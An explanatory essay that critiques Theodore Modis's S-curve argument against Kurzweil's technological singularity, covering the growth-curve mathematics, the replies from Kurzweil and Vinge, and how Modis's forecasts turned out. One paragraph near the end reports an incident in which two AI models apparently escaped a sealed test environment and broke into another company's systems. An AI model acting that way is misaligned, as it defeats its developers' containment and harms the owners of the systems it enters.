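# Theodore Modis's logistic-curve argument against the technological singularity

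## Modis, Kurzweil and the growth curves they dispute

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, argues that the technological singularity, as popularized by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, will not happen. Kurzweil expects information technology to keep improving by a steady or rising percentage every year until, around 2045, the pace of change transforms human life beyond recognition. Modis answers that nothing in nature grows that way for long. He thinks animal populations, epidemics, sales of a new product and the technologies on Kurzweil's charts all follow an S-shaped curve, which looks like Kurzweil's at first but later flattens out.

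Modis founded Growth Dynamics, an organisation for strategic forecasting and management consulting, and over several decades he has fitted logistic curves to subjects as different as American oil production and deaths from AIDS. Although he disputes Kurzweil's case for the singularity, Modis himself collected some of the best-known data used to support it.

### Kurzweil's singularity

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity grows without bound, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Kurzweil borrows the word but grants that growth rates will stay finite, and that the change will look like a break in history mainly to people who have not merged with their machines.

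Kurzweil bases the forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the thesis that the capacity and price-performance of information technology grow exponentially across successive technologies. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he attributes this growth to two feedback loops. Each stage of a technology supplies the tools for building the next. People also invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the growth rate itself. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that the doubling time had shortened from three years (1910 to 1950) to two (1950 to 1966) and then to one.

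Kurzweil agrees that no single method can sustain exponential growth indefinitely. He calls each way of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, a "paradigm", which drives exponential growth until engineers exhaust it and a new one takes over. He counts integrated circuits as the fifth paradigm in computing, and in 2001 he expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors per chip, to end by 2019 without halting the growth of computing. Modis and Kurzweil therefore both accept S-curves, but they disagree about whether the whole succession of S-curves has a ceiling of its own, and whether that ceiling is near enough to matter.

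An exponential curve does not reach infinity at any date, so Kurzweil bases the year 2045 on an estimate of computing hardware, which the research group AI Impacts reconstructed step by step in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. On his figures, in the early 2030s $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world spends about $10¹² a year on computing. Each year's new machines then add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, which is also his estimate for all living human brains. He puts the singularity later, in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶ calculations per second and one year's production amounts to a billion times all human intelligence.

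Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings. To fit them into twelve to fifteen years, computing per dollar must double every five or six months, so the 2045 date requires growth to keep accelerating, not just continue. AI Impacts also found the threshold hard to justify, since it is unclear why hardware a billion times as powerful as humanity should mark the event when hardware equal to humanity does not. In his later book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil still gives 2045 as the year by which people will connect their brains to AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold.

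Computing is only part of his case. The other part is a claim about history as a whole, that the rate of fundamental innovation doubles every decade. From this Kurzweil concludes that the twenty-first century will bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000. (A rate that doubles every ten years adds up to about 15,000 such years over a century, so the figure is roughly what the assumption implies.)

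To support it, his opening chapter plots the time between each major event and the next, starting with the origin of life. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Kurzweil chose the events on the first chart himself. A later chart pools fifteen lists of key events, and another shows 28 "canonical milestones", dates that Modis had obtained by averaging clusters of events from several lists. In his review of the book, Modis wrote that all the data in the chapter's graphs came from two of his own articles. That is fair for the pooled lists and the canonical milestones, but Kurzweil presents the first chart as his own view.

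### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer, used the word "singularity" before Kurzweil, in a narrower sense. In a 1993 paper, which Kurzweil quotes at length, Vinge tied the singularity to the arrival of "entities with greater than human intelligence". Such entities would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. Vinge compared this to evolution, in which animals adapt no faster than natural selection works, whereas humans can try out a course of action in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such mental trials at much higher speeds would leave humans as far behind as humans have left the other animals.

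The two definitions could give different dates for the singularity even on Kurzweil's own timetable. He expects computers to pass the Turing test, meaning they would be indistinguishable from people in intelligence, by the end of the 2020s, about fifteen years before his singularity. On Vinge's definition, the singularity could follow soon after that test, whatever the charts look like in 2045.

Kurzweil's and Vinge's claims also call for different refutations. To refute Kurzweil, it would be enough to show that the important technologies, or the overall rate of change, will level off far below what he projects, which a growth curve can in principle do. Levelling off is not enough to refute Vinge, because computing power could follow a perfect S-curve, flatten in the 2030s, and still have passed the point at which machines outthink the people who built them. A critic of Vinge has to show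 that the ceiling lies below that point, or that superhuman machines would not set off a runaway. Modis argues mainly against Kurzweil. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), his main statement of the case, contains a short section on superhuman machines, but the reasoning there rests mostly on grounds other than growth curves, such as the point that fast calculation is only part of intelligence.

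### Exponential and logistic growth

Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in every period, with no ceiling. Something that grows by 10 percent a year doubles about every seven years.

Logistic growth has a ceiling built in. Its rate is proportional both to what the process has already achieved and to what remains below the ceiling. One of Modis's examples is a population of rabbits in a fenced field: a few rabbits produce few young, and a field already full of rabbits has no grass for more, so the population grows fastest in between. If X is the size of the population at time t, M the ceiling and α a number that sets the steepness, the rule is

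dX/dt = α X (1 − X/M)

and its solution is the formula for the S-curve,

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t−t₀)))

where t₀ is the midpoint, the moment when X reaches half of M. The share of the ceiling reached so far, X/M, is the penetration.

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so dropping the 1 leaves X ≈ M e^(α(t−t₀)), which is exponential growth. The table below compares the two formulas using the values from Modis's illustration: a ceiling of 100, α = 0.1 and a midpoint at t = 50.

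| Time t | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic growth per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 1.83 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 4.98 | 4.74 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 13.5 | 11.9 | 1.05 |
| 40 | 36.8 | 26.9 | 1.97 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 2.50 |
| 60 | 272 | 73.1 | 1.97 |
| 80 | 2,009 | 95.3 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 14,841 | 99.3 | 0.07 |

For the first twenty periods, the two curves stay within about 5 percent of each other while each grows roughly sevenfold. Measurement errors are often that large, so data from this stretch would fit either curve. At the midpoint the exponential is twice as high as the logistic, and at t = 100 it is about 150 times as high.

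The ceiling is also very hard to estimate from early data. If it were 1,000 instead of 100 and the midpoint came 23 periods later, the logistic would start from almost the same value and reach 4.97 at t = 20, compared with 4.74 in the table. A forecaster can therefore know that a trend must eventually flatten without knowing when or at what level. Much of the dispute is about this uncertainty, because Kurzweil accepts that his exponentials will end but expects them to continue until long after the singularity.

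Growth per period, shown in the last column of the table, rises to a peak at the midpoint and then falls symmetrically. Modis calls this bell-shaped curve the logistic life cycle. Like the S-curve, it begins almost exponentially. He fits the S-curve to totals, such as the number of people alive, and the bell curve to rates, such as the amount of change that each milestone in history brought. After the midpoint, the rate falls while the total keeps rising. At t = 60 in the table, growth is a fifth below its peak, but more than a quarter of the total growth is still to come. A forecast that change will soon slow down therefore still allows for a great deal of further change.

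### What Modis has written, and what he denies

Modis came to the subject through his own data. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he fitted exponential and logistic curves to thirteen sets of milestones from the Big Bang to the present, preferred the logistic, and concluded that complexity had already reached its maximum rate of growth. Three years later the journal that published the paper, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, asked Modis and four other members of its editorial board to review Kurzweil's book. His hostile review, *The Singularity Myth* (2006), classes the book as "para-science". Modis admits in it that he gave up on the book around page 150, although he does discuss Kurzweil's later pages on the limits of growth. His 2011 extended abstract, *There Will Be No Singularity*, refers to the review as "Critique of the Singularity Thesis". The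 2012 chapter reworks and enlarges the review, and appeared in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, where replies by Vinge and Kurzweil directly follow the chapter.

His later papers put the argument in terms of complexity. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024, first published in a journal in 2022), Modis starts from the observation that entropy, or disorder, only increases in a closed system, while complexity first rises and then declines. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counts AI, which he considers about as important as the Internet, as the newest of fourteen milestones since the domestication of fire, and places the peak of complexity around the present. In his most recent paper, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he argues more tentatively that complexity "may be" at a historical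 peak and that the rise in novelty may soon begin to slow.

Modis's claim is narrower than the title of his 2012 chapter suggests. He argues there that the kind of singularity Kurzweil describes will not take place during the twenty-first century, and he leaves horizons of several hundred years to science fiction. In the 2011 abstract, he rules out runaway exponential trends only up to the middle of the century. He sets no time limit in the 2006 review, but says only that he finds "no convincing argument" that such a singularity will ever occur, not that it cannot. In the same sentence, he accepts that an impressive amount of technological progress is still to come. His evidence is a general law that all natural growth is logistic, S-curves for single trends such as American GDP and the number of transistors on a chip, and the timeline of milestones from the Big Bang to AI.

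## The argument from the growth law, and the replies of Kurzweil and Vinge

The general law gives Modis his shortest argument against Kurzweil. It has four steps:

1. Every exponential curve that describes real growth is the early part of a logistic curve.
2. Kurzweil says that information technology is now approaching the knee of its curve, the stage at which growth starts to look explosive.
3. A knee sits at a known share of the ceiling, roughly a tenth.
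4. So the technologies on Kurzweil's charts can grow only about ten times larger, which is too little for a singularity.

In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis puts the remaining growth at a factor of 7 to 10. Kurzweil accepts a far more distant limit, estimating in the epilogue of his 2005 book that the whole universe could support about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. The argument therefore depends on whether a knee in the curve can reveal how far away the ceiling is.

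### Where the knee sits

Modis finds the latest possible position for the knee by asking when an S-curve visibly parts from the exponential it resembled at first. With the formulas given earlier, the exponential is M e^(α(t−t₀)), and the S-curve equals that amount divided by 1 + e^(α(t−t₀)). If p is the penetration, then e^(α(t−t₀)) = p/(1 − p), and the gap between the curves, measured against the S-curve's current level, is

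(exponential − S-curve) / S-curve = p / (1 − p)

At 13 percent penetration the gap is 0.13/0.87, or 15 percent. Modis thinks most people would notice a gap of that size, so he takes 13 percent as the upper limit for the knee, which puts the ceiling at 7 to 8 times today's level. (His text describes the 15 percent as a fraction of the ceiling, but his table fits the current level. As a fraction of the ceiling, the gap would be only 2 percent.)

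The result depends heavily on the 15 percent threshold. Someone who could detect a gap of 5 percent would put the limit at about 5 percent penetration and the ceiling at 21 times today's level. With a threshold of 50 percent, the ceiling would be only three times today's level.

A bigger problem for Modis is that this limit gives only a minimum for the remaining growth. A trend that still looks exponential has covered at most 13 percent of its range, so a rise of "at least" sevenfold remains, as Modis himself writes, and possibly a millionfold one. To conclude that little growth remains, he also needs a lower limit for the knee, which he takes from what he calls infant mortality. He argues that a process that has achieved less than 10 percent of its final growth cannot have a serious impact on society, just as a seedling below a tenth of the tree's final height can still be eaten by a rabbit.

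This is the weakest part of the argument. Whether a rabbit can eat a seedling depends on how big the seedling is now, not on how tall the tree will be. The history of computing also contradicts the rule. Kurzweil lists machines that processed the 1890 US census and others that served the first space launches. By his count, computing has improved several billionfold since he was an undergraduate. Anyone who had noticed the impact of computers in those days and applied the 10 percent rule would have expected a further tenfold improvement at most. If Modis answered that those machines belonged to earlier, smaller S-curves, the rule would give only the ceiling of one paradigm, and Kurzweil already agrees that each paradigm has one.

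Kurzweil's own definition of the knee does not require a serious impact. In the first chapter of his book, he defines it as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes "noticeable", shortly before the explosive stage. Modis showed in 2006 that the apparent position of the knee depends on the vertical scale. When he drew the same exponential with four different scales, the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. An exponential grows at the same percentage rate throughout, so no part of it differs in shape from any other. This is a good objection to Kurzweil's talk of a knee, but it also undermines Modis's use of the knee as a reference point for measurement.

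His estimates moved a good deal between the 2006 review and the 2012 chapter:

| Growth process | Knee as share of ceiling, 2006 | Knee as share of ceiling, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 28% or 8%, depending on when the "explosion" began | 8% |
| US oil production (cumulative) | 10% | 7% |
| Transistors per chip | 3% | 12.5% |
| Growth left after the knee | under 30-fold, rounded up to under 100-fold | at most 14-fold |

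For oil and population, Modis chose the knee in hindsight, when he already knew how the curves continued. In 2012 he dated the oil knee to the early 1930s because cars had replaced almost all horses by then. For chips, he took the present as the knee because Kurzweil had said so, without observing one himself. He then counted the doublings that Gordon Moore still expected, five in 2006 (2⁵ = 32) and three in 2012 (2³ = 8). His figures for chips are therefore Moore's forecast, presented as a property of growth curves.

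Modis also applied the method to supercomputers. If Kurzweil's trend continues until 2045, which Modis doubts, a supercomputer will then perform 6×10²³ operations per second. Modis allows less than a hundredfold growth after that and concludes that the final limit lies below 10²⁵, whereas Kurzweil forecasts 10⁵⁰ and more. The arithmetic is loose, since 30 times the 2045 figure is 1.8×10²⁵ and 100 times is 6×10²⁵. Only the later factor of 14 gives a result below 10²⁵. This discrepancy is small compared with a disagreement of 25 orders of magnitude. Modis's placement of the knee in 2045 matters more, since Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that it was already near. Moving the knee forty years later raises the supposed ceiling by forty years of exponential growth.

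### What early data can show about a ceiling

Fitting a logistic curve directly to the data would avoid the knee, but Modis's own research shows why this works badly early on. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Modis and Alain Debecker fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. When the data covered at least half the curve and each point was accurate to better than 10 percent, the ceiling was uncertain by less than 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence.

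Half the curve is far more than anyone has at a knee. In his 2012 chapter, Modis used the same study to estimate the error for a curve that he took to be 23 percent complete, and found that the ceiling could be off by as much as 75 percent either way. That curve was world population since the time of Christ, for which the fit gave a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people. His fit to twentieth-century data had given 9 billion. The two ceilings for the same population differ by a factor of almost 200, far outside the stated margin. (The 23 percent cannot be right for the higher ceiling either, because the six billion people alive in 2000 were about 0.3 percent of 1.75 trillion.)

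Modis (2025) cites the 1994 study for a negative correlation between the ceiling and the steepness of a fitted curve, so a slightly gentler slope goes with a higher ceiling. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) writes that fitting programs are biased towards low ceilings, because the curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows. He tries to correct for this by running several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later, although he points out that this was within the expected error.

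Epidemics, one of his standard examples of logistic growth, carry the same risk. Early in the pandemic, *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* fitted a generalised S-curve to American cases and estimated a final total of about 1.76 million. The paper includes a warning that forecasts from early data are often "futile and misleading". The United States later reported more than 100 million cases, in a series of waves.

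Computing may still be close to a ceiling, but neither a knee in the curve nor a fit to its early part is a good reason to think so.

### Kurzweil's reply

Eden, Moor and colleagues printed Kurzweil's reply with Modis's chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*. Kurzweil accuses Modis of attacking a straw man, the claim that every exponential continues forever and that computing must therefore do so too. He says he made the point about S-curves himself in five sections of his book, but applied it only to single paradigms.

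Kurzweil says that the basic measure of a technology keeps growing across paradigms. For computing, that measure is calculations per second per constant dollar. Modis plots transistors per chip, which describes only part of one paradigm. Vacuum tubes ran out of room for improvement and gave way to transistors, which gave way to integrated circuits. Kurzweil expects three-dimensional circuits to come next, and in 2012 he could point to stacked chips in memory and image sensors. His chart of computing per dollar, updated to 2008, showed growth speeding up.

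Kurzweil dismisses most of Modis's other examples (GDP, car accidents, AIDS, population and nuclear power) because they are not information technologies. He also rejects the number of Internet users, since any count of people must level off. He says a proper measure would be the number of bits sent, or bits per constant dollar.

Kurzweil is right about most of these examples, but GDP is harder to dismiss. Modis graphed American GDP in response to a graph in Kurzweil's own book, where Kurzweil presents the growth as exponential. Technology that transformed human life would presumably affect economic output too, even if GDP is not a measure of computing.

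The charge of misrepresentation is partly fair. Modis does mention Kurzweil's succession of S-curves and gives a reason for rejecting it. His treatment of software is harder to defend. Modis says that believers in the singularity measure intelligence by speed of calculation, but Kurzweil says he devoted about a hundred pages of his book to improvements in software. When Modis reviewed the 650-page book, he had given up on it around page 150, and he still does not address the software argument in his 2012 chapter.

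That argument is important because better programs can keep capability growing after hardware slows down. Kurzweil quotes an example from the optimisation expert Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. One benchmark in linear programming does not establish a trend for all software, but it shows that computers can become more capable even if chips stop improving.

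In an email quoted in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), Kurzweil also recognised that extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart is valid only if one has shown that the trend will not saturate. He therefore worked out how much matter and energy computation requires, and concluded that physics would allow computing to improve by a further factor of trillions, about as much as it had already improved.

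This answers the claim that physics is about to stop the trend, but it does not show that engineers will get near the physical limit or that anyone will pay for the attempt. An economic or practical limit could be far lower, and Kurzweil's evidence against one is mainly that new paradigms have always arrived in the past.

That evidence has some weight by Modis's own standards. In his 2007 paper he explains that a logistic forecast holds under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that occurred during the period covered by the data. He tells marketers who worry about a rival's powerful new product that such products have appeared many times before, so the curve already allows for them. New paradigms have likewise appeared several times in the century covered by Kurzweil's chart. A forecaster following Modis's rule would therefore treat another one as normal and fit a curve to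 the whole series, not just the latest paradigm.

### Lulls and the envelope curve

Modis gives two answers to the idea that S-curves can follow one another endlessly. One is that growth slows between curves, when one is ending and the next has barely begun. As a first approximation, he expects these slow periods to last about as long as the fast ones. A lull of a decade or two could easily make a forecast for 2045 wrong, but it would not stop the growth that follows. Kurzweil's data for the twentieth century also show no long pause between paradigms.

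Modis's other answer is that the small S-curves together trace a larger one, the envelope curve, which also has a ceiling. He cites the discovery of the stable chemical elements in four phases over three centuries and the building of Italian railways in three waves. Kurzweil is too quick to call this "fractal aspect" irrelevant, because his whole case fails if computing has an envelope with a low enough ceiling.

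Two examples from other fields cannot settle whether calculations per dollar have a limit. Both examples have obvious limits, since there are only so many stable elements and so many places in Italy worth connecting by rail. It is much less clear what would limit calculations per dollar.

Modis proposes a way to estimate how complete an envelope is without seeing all of it. In his model, the small S-curves last longest around the envelope's midpoint and become shorter towards both ends. Because the pattern is symmetrical, when the small curves last only 30 percent as long as the longest one, the envelope is either about 13 percent or about 87 percent complete. The method therefore works only after the longest curve has passed. Kurzweil's paradigms do not clearly fit this pattern. He dates transistors to about 1947 and integrated circuits to about 1958, and gives Moore's law about sixty years.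 If that paradigm is the longest so far, computing has not yet shown the shortening that would place it in the second half of an envelope.

Percentage growth gives a more direct test. Dividing the logistic rule by X gives

(dX/dt) / X = α (1 − p)

so the percentage growth rate falls steadily as penetration rises. If computing per dollar doubled every 12 months at the start of an envelope, it would double every 13.8 months at 13 percent penetration and every 24 months at the midpoint. Evidence for an envelope would be a doubling time that keeps lengthening across at least one change of paradigm, in computing per constant dollar and not just in transistors per chip. A slowdown within one paradigm would not be enough, because Kurzweil predicts that too.

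Kurzweil reports the opposite, an acceleration that a single logistic cannot produce. Modis argued in 2006 that this acceleration comes from dividing by price. Processor performance rises along one logistic, processor price falls along another, and their ratio can for a time grow faster than an exponential. He would forecast each separately and then divide. This is sensible for microprocessors, and a good reason not to assume that Kurzweil's acceleration will continue. His argument does less to explain Kurzweil's series, which began with mechanical calculators, long before microprocessors existed.

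### Vinge's reply

In his one-page reply, which Eden and colleagues placed before Kurzweil's, Vinge says the critical question is what level of computation and software is enough to produce superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach it. He does not discuss knees or envelopes. He sees good progress along several lines of research. He thinks that, barring a catastrophe such as nuclear war, a future without a singularity might be the strangest outcome of all.

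Vinge's page is a weak argument that the singularity will happen, because he gives no estimate of the level required and calls himself an extreme techno-optimist. It still makes a very strong objection to Modis, because a growth ceiling above that level would not rule out the singularity.

Modis puts the limit for a supercomputer at just under 10²⁵ operations per second, and Kurzweil estimates the capacity of all living human brains at 10²⁶. If both numbers were right, growth could level off as Modis says and a single machine could still have almost a tenth of humanity's combined computing capacity. Kurzweil's estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without changing the conclusion much. Such a machine would still need suitable software, as Vinge recognizes in his question, but a logistic curve for hardware can't be used to predict when people will write it.

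### Would superhuman machines be a threat?

Modis does have separate reasons for not fearing such machines. One is that he expects people to lose interest in faster computers, as they have in faster cars and thinner pocket calculators. Mostly for this reason, he predicted in 2012 that computing would fall short of Kurzweil's 10⁵⁰ by at least 25 orders of magnitude. He had predicted the same shortfall in 2006, but had derived it from the knee.

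Demand shows no sign of fading yet, though it may one day. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent in 2025, according to *What Is the AI Singularity?*, an article from the American National Standards Institute. The comparison with cars is also doubtful. A driver gains little from a car that goes faster than roads allow, but more computing can be used for new tasks or to run more copies of the same system.

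Modis also argues that machines would lack the "physical intelligence" by which bodies grow, heal, reproduce and fight disease. Humans understand it too poorly to pass it on to machines. To acquire it themselves, machines would have to move around, gather resources and do research, which he says would already require the knowledge they were seeking.

Modis overstates the circularity. Biologists study digestion and immunity without first knowing how to build a stomach, and machines could likewise start with partial knowledge, use laboratories that people have built, and rely on people for physical work. A machine that can act through computer networks could also be dangerous without reproducing or healing like an animal. Modis's argument is better evidence that machines will depend on human industry for some time than that they will be harmless.

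Even if people did have the knowledge to give, Modis expects them to withhold the power to overtake humans, or to build in safeguards. That is hard to take for granted after an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, which Riemer and Peter (2026) recount in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. During an internal cybersecurity test, two of OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Riemer and Peter reject Altman's claim that the singularity has begun, and the break-in falls far short of machines overtaking humanity. But it shows that safeguards can fail even when a developer intends to contain its models. ANSI also reports that 88 percent of organisations now use AI in at least one business function, which suggests that people are not holding back much in practice.

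Modis's last reason is that intelligence alone achieves little. He observes that the cleverest people are generally not the richest, most powerful, most creative or happiest. That may be true, but it compares people with one another, and their abilities all lie within a fairly narrow range. Vinge compares humans with other animals, where a difference in intelligence gave one species power over the rest. Kurzweil agrees that fast hardware is not sufficient for human-level intelligence.

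Modis is confident enough in these reasons to extend his reassurance to the year 2700, although he otherwise leaves such distant dates to science fiction. None of these reasons follows from the logistic law, and the law would not strengthen them.

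## Forecasts from single trends, and what happened

In his 2012 chapter, Modis fitted S-curves to about ten trends, and for most of them he gave a date or a level at which growth would stop. Enough time has passed to check these forecasts. Kurzweil objected that most of the trends are not information technologies, but the forecasts still test Modis's method. If it cannot predict the ceiling for Internet users, there is little reason to trust it to predict the ceiling for computing.

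### American GDP

Modis fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to US real GDP (output corrected for inflation). The logistic fit much better, with a chi-square of 1,112 against 3,250 for the exponential. Chi-square adds up the squared gaps between a curve and the data, so a lower figure is better. The economy had almost reached the midpoint of the logistic curve, and Modis forecast that growth would progressively slow from 2013 onward.

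A logistic curve's percentage growth falls from the start, but the amount it adds each year peaks at the midpoint. The yearly increase in real GDP is therefore a better test than percentage growth of whether the economy has passed its midpoint. The averages below come from the official *Real Gross Domestic Product* series in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database.

| Period | Average yearly addition (billions of 2017 dollars) | Average yearly growth |
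|---|---|---|
| 1950–1973 | 159 | 4.0% |
| 1973–1993 | 229 | 2.8% |
| 1993–2013 | 356 | 2.6% |
| 2013–2024 | 499 | 2.5% |

A logistic curve centred on 2013 would rise as much in the eleven years after 2013 as in the eleven years before. The American economy grew by $304 billion a year in the earlier period and $499 billion a year in the later one. Both periods include a deep recession, so the financial crisis does not explain the difference. A later release, FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product (GDPC1)*, shows an increase of $492 billion for 2025, and BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) reports growth at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

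The last column of the table gives Modis more support. Percentage growth has fallen since the 1950s, so he was right that a single exponential fits the whole period badly. But most of the fall came before 1993, and the fall doesn't imply a midpoint in 2013.

Modis (2013), in *Long-term GDP forecasts and the prospects for growth*, made bolder forecasts for GDP per head. Without adjusting for inflation, he expected the American figure to level off at about $63,000, with yearly growth falling to 1.1 percent by 2020 and 0.5 percent by 2030. His curve gives about $54,000 for 2017, but the actual figure was about $60,000. It passed $63,000 within two years and was above $85,000 by 2024. He also forecast inflation by dividing the unadjusted curve by the inflation-adjusted one. He concluded that consumer prices would soon begin to fall slowly, but they have risen by more than a third since 2012.

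Japan was Modis's clearest case. Its nominal GDP per head had been flat for twenty years at just under 4 million yen, and he wrote that there were "no uncertainties" around the fit. By 2024 it was close to 5 million yen, which shows that a curve can look complete for two decades and then start rising again.

He was more careful about American real GDP per head, putting the midpoint in late 2005 with a 90 percent interval from 1991 to 2020. That wide interval reflects the uncertainty in the data better than the 2012 chapter's unqualified prediction of a slowdown from 2013.

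### Transistors per microprocessor

For computer chips, Modis adopted Moore's figure of three remaining doublings, or at most an eightfold rise, and put the ceiling in the late 2020s. He forced the fitted curve to level off by then rather than deriving the date from the data. He cited Intel's Poulson processor, due in 2012, as supporting evidence because it fell below the exponential trend.

Poulson had 3.1 billion transistors, so an eightfold rise would end at about 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max, released in 2023, has 92 billion on a single die (one continuous piece of silicon). Part of that difference arises because the M3 Max combines an ordinary processor with a large graphics processor. Comparing graphics chips with each other is fairer. Nvidia's largest in 2012 had 7.1 billion transistors. Its 2024 Blackwell chip has 208 billion, but on two dies of 104 billion each, joined in one package.

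| Nvidia's largest graphics chip | Rise, 2012 to 2024 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Single die | 15-fold | 3.1 years |
| Whole package | 29-fold | 2.5 years |

Modis's eightfold limit has failed, whether transistors are counted per die or per product. He was right, though, that the doubling time would lengthen. The number of transistors on a single die now takes about three years to double, up from two. Joining dies in a package makes up part of the difference, so growth per product has slowed less.

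### Internet users

Modis announced "the end of the Internet rush". He wrote that the share of people online had already reached its ceiling of 72 percent in the United States and would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union. In the rest of the world, he expected the share to rise from 18 percent to 33 percent in ten years. He offered reasons for the gap between America and Europe, including that Europeans own fewer cars and never went to the moon.

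More than 90 percent of people are now online in both places. In the rest of the world, the share was well over half by 2022. Modis expected China, India and Africa to catch up, but only after a decade of low growth while they built the infrastructure. Instead, the number of Internet users worldwide more than doubled between 2010 and 2020, as cheap smartphones reached people who had never owned a computer.

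The American forecast is the more damaging failure because it should have been easy. Modis's own 1994 study of fitting errors found that when a curve is more than half complete, its ceiling can be estimated to within 20 percent. He believed this curve was fully complete, yet the ceiling he forecast was at least a quarter too low. The study measured the effect of noisy data on a process that really is logistic with a fixed ceiling, so its error estimates didn't cover a new device that raises the ceiling.

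### Population, oil and Windows

The remaining dated forecasts have done no better, although one is still open.

| Trend | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World population | Levels off at about 9 billion | About 8.2 billion in 2025; the UN's 2024 projection has a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s |
| US oil, cumulative | Well past its midpoint, so yearly output keeps shrinking | Yearly output more than doubled between 2010 and 2024, to a record |
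| Windows | Gaps between releases shorten after Windows XP; growth ends by the late 2020s | Windows 10 stayed the newest version for over six years, longer than XP |

The logistic curve for oil production had fitted more than a century of data very closely, but fracking pushed production off the curve within a few years. Modis (2019) responded in *Forecasting energy needs with logistics* by giving fracked oil its own curve, which ends by the middle of this century. That forecast may prove right, but a forecaster who can add a new S-curve whenever production leaves the old one cannot also claim that the old curve showed where growth must stop.

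The Windows forecast relied on the envelope curve, a large S-curve made up of smaller ones that get shorter as the large one nears its end. Modis placed XP at the centre of the curve. Vista and Windows 7 lasted a little over half as long as XP, so he estimated that the technology was between 69 and 80 percent exhausted. Windows 10 then outlasted XP. Microsoft had started to deliver improvements as regular updates, which made the time between named versions a poor measure of the technology's progress.

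### Does society restrain runaway trends?

Modis has another argument that doesn't depend on getting any one ceiling right. He thinks society behaves like a "super species" that detects dangerous trends and checks them, mostly without anyone intending it. If so, people would end up preventing a runaway in technology with little need to foresee it.

Modis's best case is his forecast of deaths from AIDS. Using American data up to 1988, he predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3 percent of all deaths in the mid-1990s. The next several years of data followed his curve closely. He deserves credit for making the forecast in advance, when other forecasts were much gloomier and some people feared for the survival of the species. Modis infers that some collective, subconscious concern had limited the disease before adequate drugs existed.

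The curve cannot support that inference. The rabbit population in Modis's own example follows an S-curve without any collective concern, and an epidemic can level off because it runs short of uninfected people who are exposed to it. The timing also has a more ordinary explanation. Untreated HIV takes about ten years to cause AIDS, and new infections in the United States peaked in the mid-1980s. Around then, gay communities were promoting safer sex and blood banks were beginning to screen donations, so at least part of the restraint was conscious.

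Modis observed that the American road death rate had stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year from the mid-1920s, despite huge changes in cars, roads and laws. He took this to be a level that society tolerates and defends. Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars in the 1960s coincided with a small peak in deaths. Modis suggests that Nader was unknowingly helping to keep deaths at that level, and that someone else would have raised the alarm if he had not.

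Modis's chart of US traffic deaths ends in 1980. The annual rate has since dropped to about 12 per 100,000 people, half the level he thought society was maintaining. He attributes the decline to people flying instead of driving, but Americans drove more than twice as many miles in 2023 as in 1980. Deaths per mile fell sharply, and the more likely causes are seat belts, airbags, better emergency care and action against drunk driving. Most of these were deliberate efforts to reduce deaths.

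Modis argues that nuclear power grew too fast in the 1970s, compared with coal, oil and gas before it, and that environmentalists then slowed it to its natural pace while acting "more like puppets" than free agents. He drew the line for that natural pace by analogy with the other fuels, without fitting it to nuclear data. The same chart, first drawn in 1988, showed coal in steady decline, but coal kept its share, and world coal consumption reached new records in the 2020s. On his account, then, society pushed nuclear power back to its natural curve but has not done the same for coal. Modis writes that the gap in coal is building up pressure on the system, an explanation that makes his theory compatible with the outcome whether or not a fuel returns to its curve.

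Modis's account of population is more convincing because he gives a cause that researchers can check separately. He argues that as living standards rise, people find things they would rather do than have more children. That explanation would be just as good if population did not follow a logistic curve.

### Is AI levelling off?

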